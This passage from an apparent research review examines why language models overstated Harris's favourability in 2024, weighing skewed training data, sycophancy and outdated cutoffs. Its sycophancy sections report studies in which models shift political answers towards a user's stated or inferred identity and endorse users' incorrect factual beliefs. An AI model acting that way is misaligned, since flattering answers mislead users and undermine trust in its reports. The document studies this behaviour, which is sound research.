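| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main training | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later training on filtered text | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, main training | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, main training | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction examples | OLMo 3, post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
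| Preference data | OLMo 3, post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The ratio depends partly on which documents developers keep. The main collection for OLMo 2, the previous version, had about 2.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

Ceron and colleagues checked the labelling on 2,923 American news articles that people had already classified. The two models identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 documents from training data, they identified 81% and 89%. Because the models missed a larger share of the left-leaning text, the true ratios may be higher than those in the table.

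It is harder to tell how often the models gave neutral documents a political label. They did so for 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate must have been lower in the main training collections, where only 4.5% to 6.2% of all documents received a political label. But if the models mislabelled even 2% of the neutral documents there, about a third or more of the political labels would be wrong. The test on 145 training documents can't measure this error because it included no neutral documents.

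A second check counted documents from 94 popular American news outlets in the three collections that record web addresses. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents. However, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were classified as left-leaning, so their share would have been similar if every outlet had contributed equally. This suggests that much of the imbalance comes from the mix of large news outlets, and less from developers' choices among them.

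### Stances in the data and in the models

Ceron and colleagues then compared the opinions in the data with those in the models' answers. They used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether each political document supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. A collection's stance on a policy is

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a stance of 0.59. On tougher law and order the counts were 705 and 919, for a stance of −0.13.

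To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They gave each model every statement in six wordings, with 12 versions of the instructions, and collected 30 answers for each combination. That gave 2,160 answers per statement, which they averaged on a scale from −1 to 1. Across the eight policies, the average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

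Each correlation is based on only eight points. For Falcon2, the correlation was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66, and the interval included zero.

The collections are also so similar that the result can't show that a model took its opinions from its own data. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile correlated at 0.997, so Falcon2 must match Pythia's training data nearly as well as its own. Any other influence that made models favour welfare spending and environmental protection would produce a similar correlation. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge they haven't established that changing the data would change the models.

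The study also concerns policies, and a writer can argue for a larger welfare state while accurately reporting that 47% of voters like Harris. The researchers asked the models whether they agreed with statements, but did not ask what share of the public would agree.

### What these ratios could do to favourability

A rough calculation shows how large an error these ratios might cause. Suppose that all political text comes from two camps. In the left-leaning camp 95% of writers like Harris and 5% like Trump, and in the right-leaning camp the figures are reversed. Suppose also that the model treats each camp's share of the text as its share of the electorate. If d is the left-leaning share of the text, the predicted favourability in per cent is

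Harris: 95d + 5(1 − d) = 5 + 90d

Trump: 5d + 95(1 − d) = 95 − 90d.

Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77 makes d about 0.64, which gives roughly 62% for Harris and 38% for Trump. The Pile's ratio gives about 70% and 30%.

In 2024 the median prediction for Harris was about 60%. A ratio of only 1.6 would produce that figure and put Trump at 40%, about six points below the exit poll. Some of the 2024 comparisons are compatible with an error of that size for Trump. A skew in volume could therefore explain a typical model's answers.

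This view can't explain the predictions of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. A prediction above 80% for Harris would require more than five left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and that skew would put the prediction for Trump below 20%. The models' average estimates for Trump were all within about 10 points of one another, and none was near that low. For these two models, something must have raised the estimate for Harris without lowering the one for Trump by a similar amount.

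### Experiments that changed the text

Changing a model's training text and measuring the result gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Jiang and colleagues did this before ChatGPT became popular, using GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They trained one copy on 4.76 million tweets from Democratic accounts and another on the same number from Republican accounts. All the tweets were from before 10 April 2020, when the American National Election Studies began a survey of 3,080 adults. Respondents rated 30 people and groups, including Trump, Harris and 14 other named individuals, on a scale from 0 to 100.

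The researchers had each model complete a phrase such as "Kamala Harris is the" 1,000 times. A program scored every completion as negative, neutral or positive, and the researchers used each model's average score as a measure of its party's attitude. The training text clearly affected the completions. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero", and the Republican model's was "liar".

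With the best wording, the models identified which party was warmer towards a person or group 97% of the time. Always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%. A simpler method, averaging the tone of tweets that contained a surname or keyword, scored 93%.

That test required only that the model put the two parties' ratings in the right order. Democrats gave Harris an average rating of 52 and Republicans gave her 19, so a model that implied ratings of 90 and 40 would have counted as correct. The result shows that a model trained on partisan text learns partisan attitudes to named politicians, but not that it gets the size of those attitudes right.

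Training on both parties' tweets together produced a much worse model. When its prompts began with "As a Democrat, I think" or "As a Republican, I think", the model identified the warmer party at most 55% of the time. The researchers suspect that the opposing sentiments cancelled out. Large modern models separate the parties' views far better, but the experiment shows that training on mixed text doesn't automatically preserve who holds which opinion.

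In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) used news instead of tweets. They chose BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, because its original training text was only Wikipedia and books. They trained each copy further on a week of coronavirus stories from one outlet, either CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio. Each copy then filled a gap in a sentence based on a survey question, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". The researchers compared the results with the answers of people who named that outlet as their main news source.

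The correlation between the models' scores and the survey answers was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the news stories. For questions about the economy and people's finances, it was only 0.10. Chu and colleagues warn that they didn't measure whether the news caused people's opinions. But the differences between the copies of BERT must have come from the news text, because the researchers changed nothing else.

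The study doesn't cover politicians, and its method would hide the kind of error found for Harris. The researchers turned BERT's scores into percentages by fitting a statistical model to real survey results, which would have corrected the scores if they had been too high throughout.

A more recent experiment did involve political leaders. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued training separate versions of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on three kinds of Chinese text: news articles scripted by the government, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects and from similar dates, and a random selection of other Chinese web pages. Each version then went through the same English-language post-training.

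After further training on 6,400 scripted articles, Llama 2 answered questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. Because the scripted and unscripted articles covered similar events, the difference in their effects suggests that how the articles were written mattered, not just how many there were. Waight and colleagues call the experiment an imperfect approximation of training a model from scratch on different text. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles may have influenced it more than the same number in English would have.

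The experiment measured how favourably the model wrote about China's leaders, not its estimate of the share of Chinese citizens who approved of them. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) did measure estimates of public opinion. The researchers trained models on different groups' answers to 3,362 survey questions, which reduced the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46%. But they didn't change the political balance of the original training text. Training on poll results could improve estimates whatever had caused the errors, so the improvement doesn't show that skewed text caused them.

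### How models describe politicians

Commercial models describe some politicians more warmly than others. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They first gave each model a plain prompt such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". Then, in a new conversation, they had the same model read the description and rate the writer's probable opinion of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The first prompt didn't mention opinions, so the descriptions resemble what an ordinary user would see.

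Prompts in Chinese produced relatively warm descriptions of figures sympathetic to the Chinese state, while prompts in English, French and Spanish produced warmer descriptions of advocates of human rights, equality and minority groups. The differences were larger when the developer's country changed as well as the language. American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more warmly than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models described many Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders more warmly.

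If the text in each language shaped a model's descriptions, one would expect the same model to give different assessments in different languages. But American models also differed from each other in English. Google's Gemini described people associated with progressive values more favourably than xAI's Grok did. These differences could come from the choice of training text or from post-training, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to separate the two.

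In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had models write about 290 public figures on the American left and right, including presidents, senators, governors, judges and journalists. GPT-4o mini scored the tone of each text as −1, 0 or +1. Assistants tended to write more positively about people on the left. Base models showed a much milder version of the same asymmetry.

The result for base models suggests that the original training text has some effect but is not the whole cause. Rozado adds that base models often produce incoherent text, which could make a real leaning look smaller than it is.

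Some likely sources of training text show a similar pattern. Vlahos and colleagues had four language models judge the neutrality of Wikipedia articles on 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. The models found a bias in about 30% of their ratings, more often for the politician than against. Wikipedia was more favourable to politicians from socially liberal parties. However, the models disagreed widely. Across Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by Grok, Claude rated 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. The models may also share some of the biases they were asked to find.

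Models don't always repeat what the press has written. The press published many stories about Biden's age and health in 2024, yet *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* reports that models associated the word "weak" about equally with Biden, Harris and Trump. Its researchers suspect that a deliberate safeguard explains this result.

### From a warm description to a high percentage

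Favourable training text would explain the 2024 errors only if a model's tone about a politician also affected its estimate of how many voters like that politician. The training text contains both opinions of Harris and reports of what the public thought of her. A request to predict voters' answers to a favourability question most resembles the reports, so a model could draw on them regardless of its own tone about her.

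Tone might matter when the model has few relevant polls to draw on, or the prompt doesn't bring them up. The model might then produce a percentage that fits its general picture of the politician. This is plausible, but these studies didn't test it. Buyl and colleagues and Rozado collected descriptions without asking for popularity estimates, and Parikh and colleagues analysed estimates without comparing them with descriptions.

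Comparing two studies gives a small hint that models that lean further left overstate Harris's favourability more. Rozado ranked 20 assistants from least to most biased, using four combined measures of political leaning, and found that all of them leaned left. GPT-3.5 Turbo came 10th, GPT-4 Turbo 15th and GPT-4o 17th. In the favourability study, GPT-3.5 Turbo was one of the two models closest to the polls on Harris, and the other two OpenAI models overstated her favourability most. Google's models are harder to compare because the studies covered different versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash were the most biased in Rozado's ranking, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, with web search, was the other model closest to the polls. These are too few models to establish a relationship.

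The adjectives that models chose in 2024 were mostly kinder to Harris than to Trump, but they don't show whether a model's tone affected its estimates. Researchers could test this directly by having one model describe a hundred politicians and estimate each one's favourability, then checking whether it most overestimated the politicians it described most warmly. A stronger test would be to add favourable articles without poll figures to a model's training text and check whether its estimates rose.

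### Trump's decade of coverage

Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models did better on Trump because the press had covered him heavily for a decade, while Harris became a candidate only months before the election. With less coverage of her to draw on, the models would have had to extrapolate.

The amount of text about Trump and Harris differed greatly, at least on Twitter. In the tweets that Jiang and colleagues collected from 2019 and early 2020, "Trump" appeared about 28 times as often as "Harris". Surnames are a crude measure, and with full names the ratio was about 4. The tweets also predate Harris's vice presidency, which began in January 2021. In the training data that Ceron and colleagues examined, presidential politics was among the 20 most common topics in both left- and right-leaning documents. The topic's most characteristic words included the names Trump, Obama and Clinton,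 but not Harris.

A shortage of Harris polls in the training text could explain why models disagreed. Models trained on many polls of Trump would give similar figures for him, but their figures for Harris could differ more if the text contained fewer polls of her. This fits the 2024 results, in which the averages varied much more for Harris than for Trump.

Changes in the models' predictions over time are weaker evidence. GPT-4o gave the same prediction for Trump throughout the study, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search changed its prediction almost daily. Parikh and colleagues suggest that extensive coverage could cause both patterns, by fixing one model's estimate and making the other's shift with conflicting news. This explanation is hard to test because it allows for either no change or constant change.

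The main difficulty is that a lack of information doesn't by itself push estimates upwards. If the models had simply been guessing, some should have guessed too low, but all nine were too high. One way to picture an estimate is as a weighted average,

estimate = w × e + (1 − w) × m,

where e is the favourability that the text about Harris suggests, m is the figure the model would give for a politician it had no information about, and w, between 0 and 1, grows with the amount of information. If e is 47% and m is 50%, the estimate can never exceed 50%. To reach 60% with equal weights, m would have to be 73%. To reach 80%, m would have to be at least 80%, even if the model ignored everything written about Harris.

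Such a high starting point would be strange for an unfamiliar politician. Newcomers often have low favourability, such as AP-NORC's figure of 27% for Vance, because many people have no opinion of them. The coverage argument therefore needs another premise to explain why the models' guesses about Harris were too high.

One possible skew is that the people who write about a lesser-known politician are mostly supporters. An example is Andrew Yang, a businessman who ran for the Democratic nomination in 2020. When Jiang and colleagues ranked 16 public figures by the tone of tweets about them, Yang came first among Democratic accounts and third among Republican ones. But in the survey, Democrats gave Yang an average of 49 out of 100, the lowest rating of the ten Democratic politicians on the list. The models trained on the tweets also rated Yang highly, which the researchers attribute to Twitter's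 unrepresentative users. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that skewed text inflates a model's estimate of a named politician's popularity.

Enthusiasm among a small group of supporters is a less convincing explanation for Harris, because her critics were writing about her too. Republican accounts mentioned her 5,416 times, compared with 6,753 times for Democratic accounts, and Republicans in the survey rated her very low.

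Another possibility is that models had seen little text about Harris and filled the gap with what they had learned about Democratic politicians in general, from text that leaned left. The skew in the volume or warmth of that text would then determine the direction of the error, and the thin coverage of Harris would determine how much the skew mattered. This could explain why Harris's figure rose far more than Trump's fell. If so, models should also overstate the favourability of other little-known Democrats and understate that of little-known Republicans such as Vance.

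At least one model had some information about Harris's standing. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a favourability of 42% on 23 September 2024, it called this "a slight improvement" on current polls. Any polling information behind that answer suggested a figure below 42% and would have lowered an estimate.

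## The view that models answer to suit the person asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. A model might give Harris a high favourability figure because that seems likely to please the person asking. This distortion would vary from user to user, whereas a skew in the training text would affect answers to all users alike.

The prompts used to produce the 2024 favourability figures contained no information about the user. Sycophancy could have affected those figures only if the models used the question itself to infer who was asking, then shifted their answers towards that person's presumed views.

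### How training can reward agreement

Post-training often relies on human raters. Timoneda (2026) describes the usual steps in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. The model writes four to nine answers to a prompt, and raters rank them. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, so the reward model learns to score agreement highly, whether or not the developers wanted that.

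Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect. Reward models usually treat the gap between two answers' scores as the log-odds that a rater would prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The gap in scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard form of this training, the ideal result multiplies the model's original odds of giving A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where β controls how closely the model must keep to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 58, and a model that used to agree half the time would agree 98% of the time. Actual training may stop well short of that, and raters also reward accuracy, but the example shows how a slight preference can become a strong habit.

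Researchers documented this tendency soon after such assistants appeared. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez and colleagues (2023) found that models repeatedly gave the answer a user preferred, and that training on human preferences could make this worse. Sharma and colleagues (2024) extended the finding to factual questions. Models that had answered correctly often changed their answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", as Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) recount in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Training on human preferences is probably not the only cause. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also cite Wei and colleagues (2024), who found that larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, agreed more with users on matters of opinion.

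### What a model infers about its user

In those early experiments, the user gave an opinion or challenged an answer. People often do neither, but a model can still pick up clues about them. Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks and send it an average of 90 messages each. The students then rated political explanations that models had written with and without access to those conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred the political views of 45% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 71%. Access to the conversations made the explanations reflect a student's views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

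An experiment on personal advice gives some evidence that such inferences influence the answer. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models what the writer of each message wanted. On requests for personal advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the replies. They then found patterns in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked these descriptions. Strengthening the patterns linked to a need for support made the models' advice more validating, and weakening them made it less so. The researchers call the patterns "assumptions" for convenience and don't claim that models hold beliefs about their users.

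### Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that models adapt their answers to the person asking, even when the prompt doesn't mention anyone. Earlier researchers had given models political questionnaires and found that they answered like people on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models were partly answering to suit the sort of person who gives them such questionnaires.

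In April 2026, researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 62 agree-or-disagree statements in the Political Compass Test, 25 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel surveys of 2017 to 2021. The Panel surveys show how real Democrats and Republicans answered.

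Every model first answered every question with no description of the user. The researchers then repeated the two shorter tests, and the 500 panel questions that most divided the parties, under six conditions. One used the plain question again. Two opened with a partisan identity, using the sentence "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "conservative Republican". Two introduced the user as a think tank researcher, with "I'm a researcher at the Center for American Progress studying policy attitudes" or the same sentence naming the conservative Heritage Foundation instead of the progressive centre. The sixth introduced a university researcher studying how language models respond to survey questions. The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

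For the panel questions, Törnberg and Schimmel used the earth mover's distance to measure how far each answer was from those of Democrats and of Republicans. If 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans favour a policy, a model that answers "favour" is 0.3 away from the Democrats and 0.7 away from the Republicans. They then counted the questions on which each model was closer to the Democrats. In a smaller test on the 30 most partisan questions, they prompted the model to identify the option "the person asking this question wants to hear" before giving its own answer.

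| Asker in the prompt | Model's answer closer to Democrats, range over six models | Model says the asker wants the Democratic answer, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker was conservative, the share of Democrat-like answers fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Five of the six models also moved from the left half of the Political Compass to the right half. GPT-4o stayed in the left half, moving from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2. When the asker was progressive, the share of Democrat-like answers rose by only 10 to 17 points.

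Törnberg and Schimmel put the rightward shift at about eight times the leftward one. The average distance between the model's answers and those of Republicans fell by 0.081 for the conservative asker, while the average distance to Democrats' answers fell by only 0.010 for the progressive one. The exact ratio means little because the leftward shift is so close to zero. The researchers ran the test three more times, and the leftward shift averaged 0.000 over the four runs. The distance measure may also understate movement to the left, because an answer can move past the average Democrat and become more clearly Democratic without getting closer to what most Democrats said.

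When the prompt did not describe the asker, the models picked the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted 75% of the time and the Republican one 11% of the time, nearly the same as for a progressive asker. In a separate test, the models described the likely asker in their own words. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or similar figure, and most gave the multiple-choice format as the reason. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a plain questionnaire is not a neutral prompt, and that its results partly reflect sycophancy towards an asker with left-leaning expectations.

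### Other explanations for the shift

The experiment clearly shows that models change their political answers when the prompt says the asker is conservative. When the prompt doesn't describe anyone, it's much less clear that models answer as they do because they infer that the asker leans left.

Part of the asymmetry is a ceiling effect. If a model already gives Democrat-like answers to 75% of questions, that share can rise by at most 25 points but fall by up to 75. The progressive sentence closed about 40% to 70% of the gap to 100%, and the conservative sentence removed about 40% to 80% of the Democrat-like answers, so the two effects are fairly similar relative to how far the share could move in each direction.

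Törnberg and Schimmel themselves suggest the ceiling effect, which they consider a better explanation than the idea that training has made models resist conservative cues. The models that leaned furthest left when no asker was described moved furthest right when the asker was described as conservative, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that a model with firm left-wing views should have moved less.

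That correlation is weak evidence. With six models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The starting position is also part of both variables, since the shift is the difference between the starting and final positions. If all six models gave a conservative the same answers, the correlation would be 1, whether they were answering to suit the asker or following an instruction.

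"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is ambiguous, and a model might treat it as an instruction to speak for conservatives. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some instruction-following "almost certainly contributes", but they cite the correlation again and reply that the models predicted the asker wanted a Democratic answer even in the plain condition, which had no such sentence to misread. But what a model predicts from a plain question doesn't show how it interprets a different sentence. The think-tank conditions are better evidence, because "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation" doesn't sound like a request to speak for anybody, yet it also moved the answers to the right, though by less.

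Introducing the asker as a university researcher made almost no difference. Each model's share of Democrat-like answers stayed within 5 points of its share for the plain question, so the models do not move to the right after just any introduction. Törnberg and Schimmel would expect this result if the models already treated the plain question as coming from an academic. But the result would be the same if the models leaned left without assuming anything about the asker, and mentioning a researcher did not shift that lean.

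The models' statements about what the asker wants have a similar problem. The models gave the asker's preferred answer and their own in the same reply, so they may have attributed their own answers to the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its reasons can differ from the computation that produced the answer, and they treat the statements only as evidence of how models interpret the prompt. Even that evidence is mixed. When the models described the asker in their own words, the asker's average position was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

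Törnberg and Schimmel ran a more direct test on the 30 most partisan questions, replacing the supposed academic with an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework, or a retiree who had received a survey in the post. If the models leaned left mainly to please an academic, their answers to the retiree should have moved well towards the centre. Their answers moved away from those of Democrats by only 0.032 for the retiree and 0.035 for the ordinary American, and not at all for the student, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican. GPT-5 accounted for about two-thirds of the small shift for the ordinary American, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini moved slightly the other way.

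Most of these models still gave left-leaning answers when the asker changed, as long as the new asker had no declared party. Törnberg and Schimmel say they haven't shown that the lean would disappear under a truly neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone could write one.

Two other comparisons of default answers with personalised ones disagree. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a small study of ChatGPT, found that its answers without any user information most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users. This could mean that ChatGPT answered as if the user leaned left, or that its default answers already leaned left and changed little for left-leaning users. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* found that GPT-4o's default answers in the 2024 election dataset were slightly more similar to those it gave after "I am a Republican"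 than to those after "I am a Democrat". That comparison measured the similarity of the text, not its political direction, but it doesn't support the idea that GPT-4o answered as if a user who stated no party was a Democrat.

### Separating identity from opinion

A model could react to its guess about who is asking only if it responds to who people are, not just to what they say. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the two influences separately in 13 models. They wrote 450 short news items about policy, each with evidence for both the left and the right. In one item, a higher minimum wage had raised low-paid workers' earnings by 20%, while 12% of small businesses had moved away.

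The models commented on every item under four conditions: with no information about the user, with an identity, with an opinion, or with both. The identity was a description of one of the nine groups in Pew's 2021 political typology, from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. The opinion was a first-person argument for one side, with no hint of who had written it. Three language models, two of which were among the 13 being tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers then measured how far the average score moved from the condition with no user information.

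All 13 models moved towards the views associated with the user's identity, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The size of the shift varied widely. Fu and colleagues measured the gap between each model's largest rightward and leftward shifts. It was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 14.4 for GLM-4.7, but only 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2.

Stated opinions produced almost the opposite ranking. Llama had a gap of 10.3 points and Mistral 8.3, while Qwen3-32B had a gap of only 1.1. Kimi's gap was −5.2, meaning it leaned against the user's opinion. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between susceptibility to identity and susceptibility to stated opinions was −0.76. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have rated Kimi as resistant to sycophancy, although it reacted more to identity than any other model.

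When models were given both the user's identity and opinion, their answers shifted by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points in either direction, depending on the model. This was less than the sum of the separate shifts, which ranged from 6.6 to 10.5 points, possibly because an opinion already suggests what kind of person holds it, so the identity adds little new information. When the two conflicted, the answers sometimes shifted toward the user's identity. After a user described as a Committed Conservative argued for the left-wing side, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points.

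Fu and colleagues put the identity in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and labelled it as the background of the user who would read the analysis. This makes it harder to mistake for a request to speak as a conservative, though a model might still take it as an invitation to tailor the analysis. The identities also included opinions. The description of Faith and Flag Conservatives mentioned their strong support for Trump and their preference for military strength over diplomacy, and military spending was one of the policy topics. Some of the identity effect may therefore be a response to stated views.

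The exact sizes are also uncertain. On 100 responses to users with both an identity and an opinion, the three judging models' scores correlated at 0.63 with those of human raters. That is enough to trust the general direction, but not small differences between models.

Newer models still adapt to a user's declared politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, short biographies that varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education, then asked them questions from national election surveys. All eight models with enough usable answers shifted their answers left for liberal users and right for conservative ones. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had little effect, so these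 models don't seem to infer much about a user's politics from demographic details alone.

When the same researchers changed the wording of the questions instead of the user, they found an asymmetry opposite to Törnberg and Schimmel's. Terms and premises associated with the side that liberal users favoured moved answers by 0.74 points from the baseline, while those associated with the other side moved them by 0.23. So conservative cues do not always have more effect than liberal ones, and models are not always too far left to move further left.

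Developers' safeguards add to the differences. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk and then asked about one of five topics. On abortion, OpenAI's model agreed with users on both sides, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. xAI's Grok adapted to conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but its answers did not move towards those users' views.

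Sycophancy could also affect simulated respondents, even though the prompt tells the model whom to imitate. Fu and colleagues gave five models a political persona and repeated their experiment. The persona changed the models' average position, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity or opinion shifted their answers. A model playing a moderate Florida voter may therefore still adjust its answers to the apparent politics of the person running the survey.

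### From the model's own view to the public's

All these experiments asked models for their own views or for political commentary. Törnberg and Schimmel's sentences include the words "I want your view". But a question about the share of voters who like Harris has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who asks. A conservative who asks it may well want the true figure, even if it is unwelcome.

Sycophancy could explain the 2024 errors only if the models inferred that the asker wanted a high figure for Harris. The prompts included no earlier conversation, so the only clue to who was asking was the question, which asked for a prediction of an exit-poll result. Judging by the descriptions that Törnberg and Schimmel collected, a model would probably take the asker for a pollster or researcher, and even a left-leaning pollster wants an accurate prediction. Models expected a Democratic answer 75%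 of the time, but that finding came from partisan questions about policy and may not apply to a request for a forecast.

The tendency to suit the person asking would also have to affect factual estimates. It can do so when the user suggests a wrong answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs on factual questions 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference. The effect depended on the user naming an answer, which the 2024 prompts did not do.

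Models seem to tailor factual answers less when the user doesn't suggest an answer. Cheng and colleagues could make a model's personal advice more or less sycophantic by changing its internal representation of the user, but the same changes had small and inconsistent effects on its answers to factual questions. In Timoneda's conversations, five of the six systems took the same position on climate change and Nazism with every user.

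Models might agree with the person asking more readily about a politician's favourability than about more settled subjects. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested for this kind of difference by presenting a model with opposite claims about the same topic. On some matters of taste, such as cats or dogs and tea or coffee, the model agreed with each side at least 95% of the time, though on books or films it mostly kept to one side. On the shape of the Earth, it always agreed with one side and never with the other. Results for popular claims about health and nature fell in between. The model usually agreed with both sides about sugar, but mostly kept to one side about breakfast and goldfish. A model may keep to one answer about a politician's favourability more consistently if it has seen many polls of that politician than if it has seen few.

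Sycophancy would also have to raise the estimate for Harris without lowering Trump's by much. But someone who hoped to hear that Harris was popular would presumably be just as glad to hear that Trump was not. If sycophancy had lowered Trump's estimate by the median error for Harris, it would have put him at about 33%, down from 46% in the exit poll. For the models that placed Harris above 80%, a drop as large as their own error for Harris would have put him below 13%. The actual estimates for Trump showed no such drop.

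A defender of the sycophancy explanation could reply that the models had seen far more polls of Trump, so the same tendency to please the user changed their estimate for him less. That is reasonable, since an estimate based on more data should be harder to shift. But the explanation would then depend on the thin coverage of Harris, much as the argument from skewed text does. The two explanations would predict nearly the same errors for an unnamed user and differ only in how they expect the answers to change with the asker.

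*BASIL* (2025) measures this effect on estimates by comparing the probabilities a model gives when the prompt mentions nobody's opinion, when it mentions a third party's belief, and when it attributes the same belief to the user. The third-party condition is important because a belief can be evidence. If an informed person thinks that Harris is at 55%, a sensible forecaster might move towards that figure. Only the extra movement when the belief belongs to the user counts as sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that Atwell and colleagues (2025) used a Bayesian approach of this kind and found that models moved further towards users' beliefs than the evidence justified. Sycophancy can therefore distort a numerical estimate, at least when the user has stated a belief.

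No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model's estimate of a politician's favourability changes with who is asking. The "I am a Democrat" prompts that Parikh and colleagues set aside could be used for such a test.

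## The view that the public moved and the model did not

A model's training text ends at its cutoff, but public opinion keeps changing. If a politician becomes less popular after the cutoff, a model that correctly learned the earlier approval rating will overstate the current one and look biased when compared with today's polls. On this view, part of what looks like political bias is an accurate picture of earlier public opinion, and it would appear regardless of who wrote the training text or who is asking.

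Changes in opinion after a model's training cutoff must cause some of the errors, because the model has no data from later polls unless it retrieves them. How much these changes matter depends on how far opinion has moved since the cutoff, and in which direction.

### Splitting an error at the cutoff

Let P be the model's prediction, C the politician's actual favourability at the training cutoff, and N the actual favourability now. Subtracting and adding C gives

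P − N = (P − C) + (C − N).

P − C is the error the prediction would have had at the cutoff. C − N is the support the politician has lost since then, and it is negative if the politician has gained support. A model with perfect but outdated knowledge has P = C, so its whole error is C − N.

Harris's ratings show how large this effect can be. Gallup measured her favourability at 53% shortly after she became vice president in 2021, according to Axios' *Poll* (2024). The Hill's *Harris's favorability surges among Democrats, independents* reported that it had fallen to 34% by June 2024. A model that had learned only the 2021 figure would have overestimated her favourability by 19 points in June 2024, even if its training text had no political skew.

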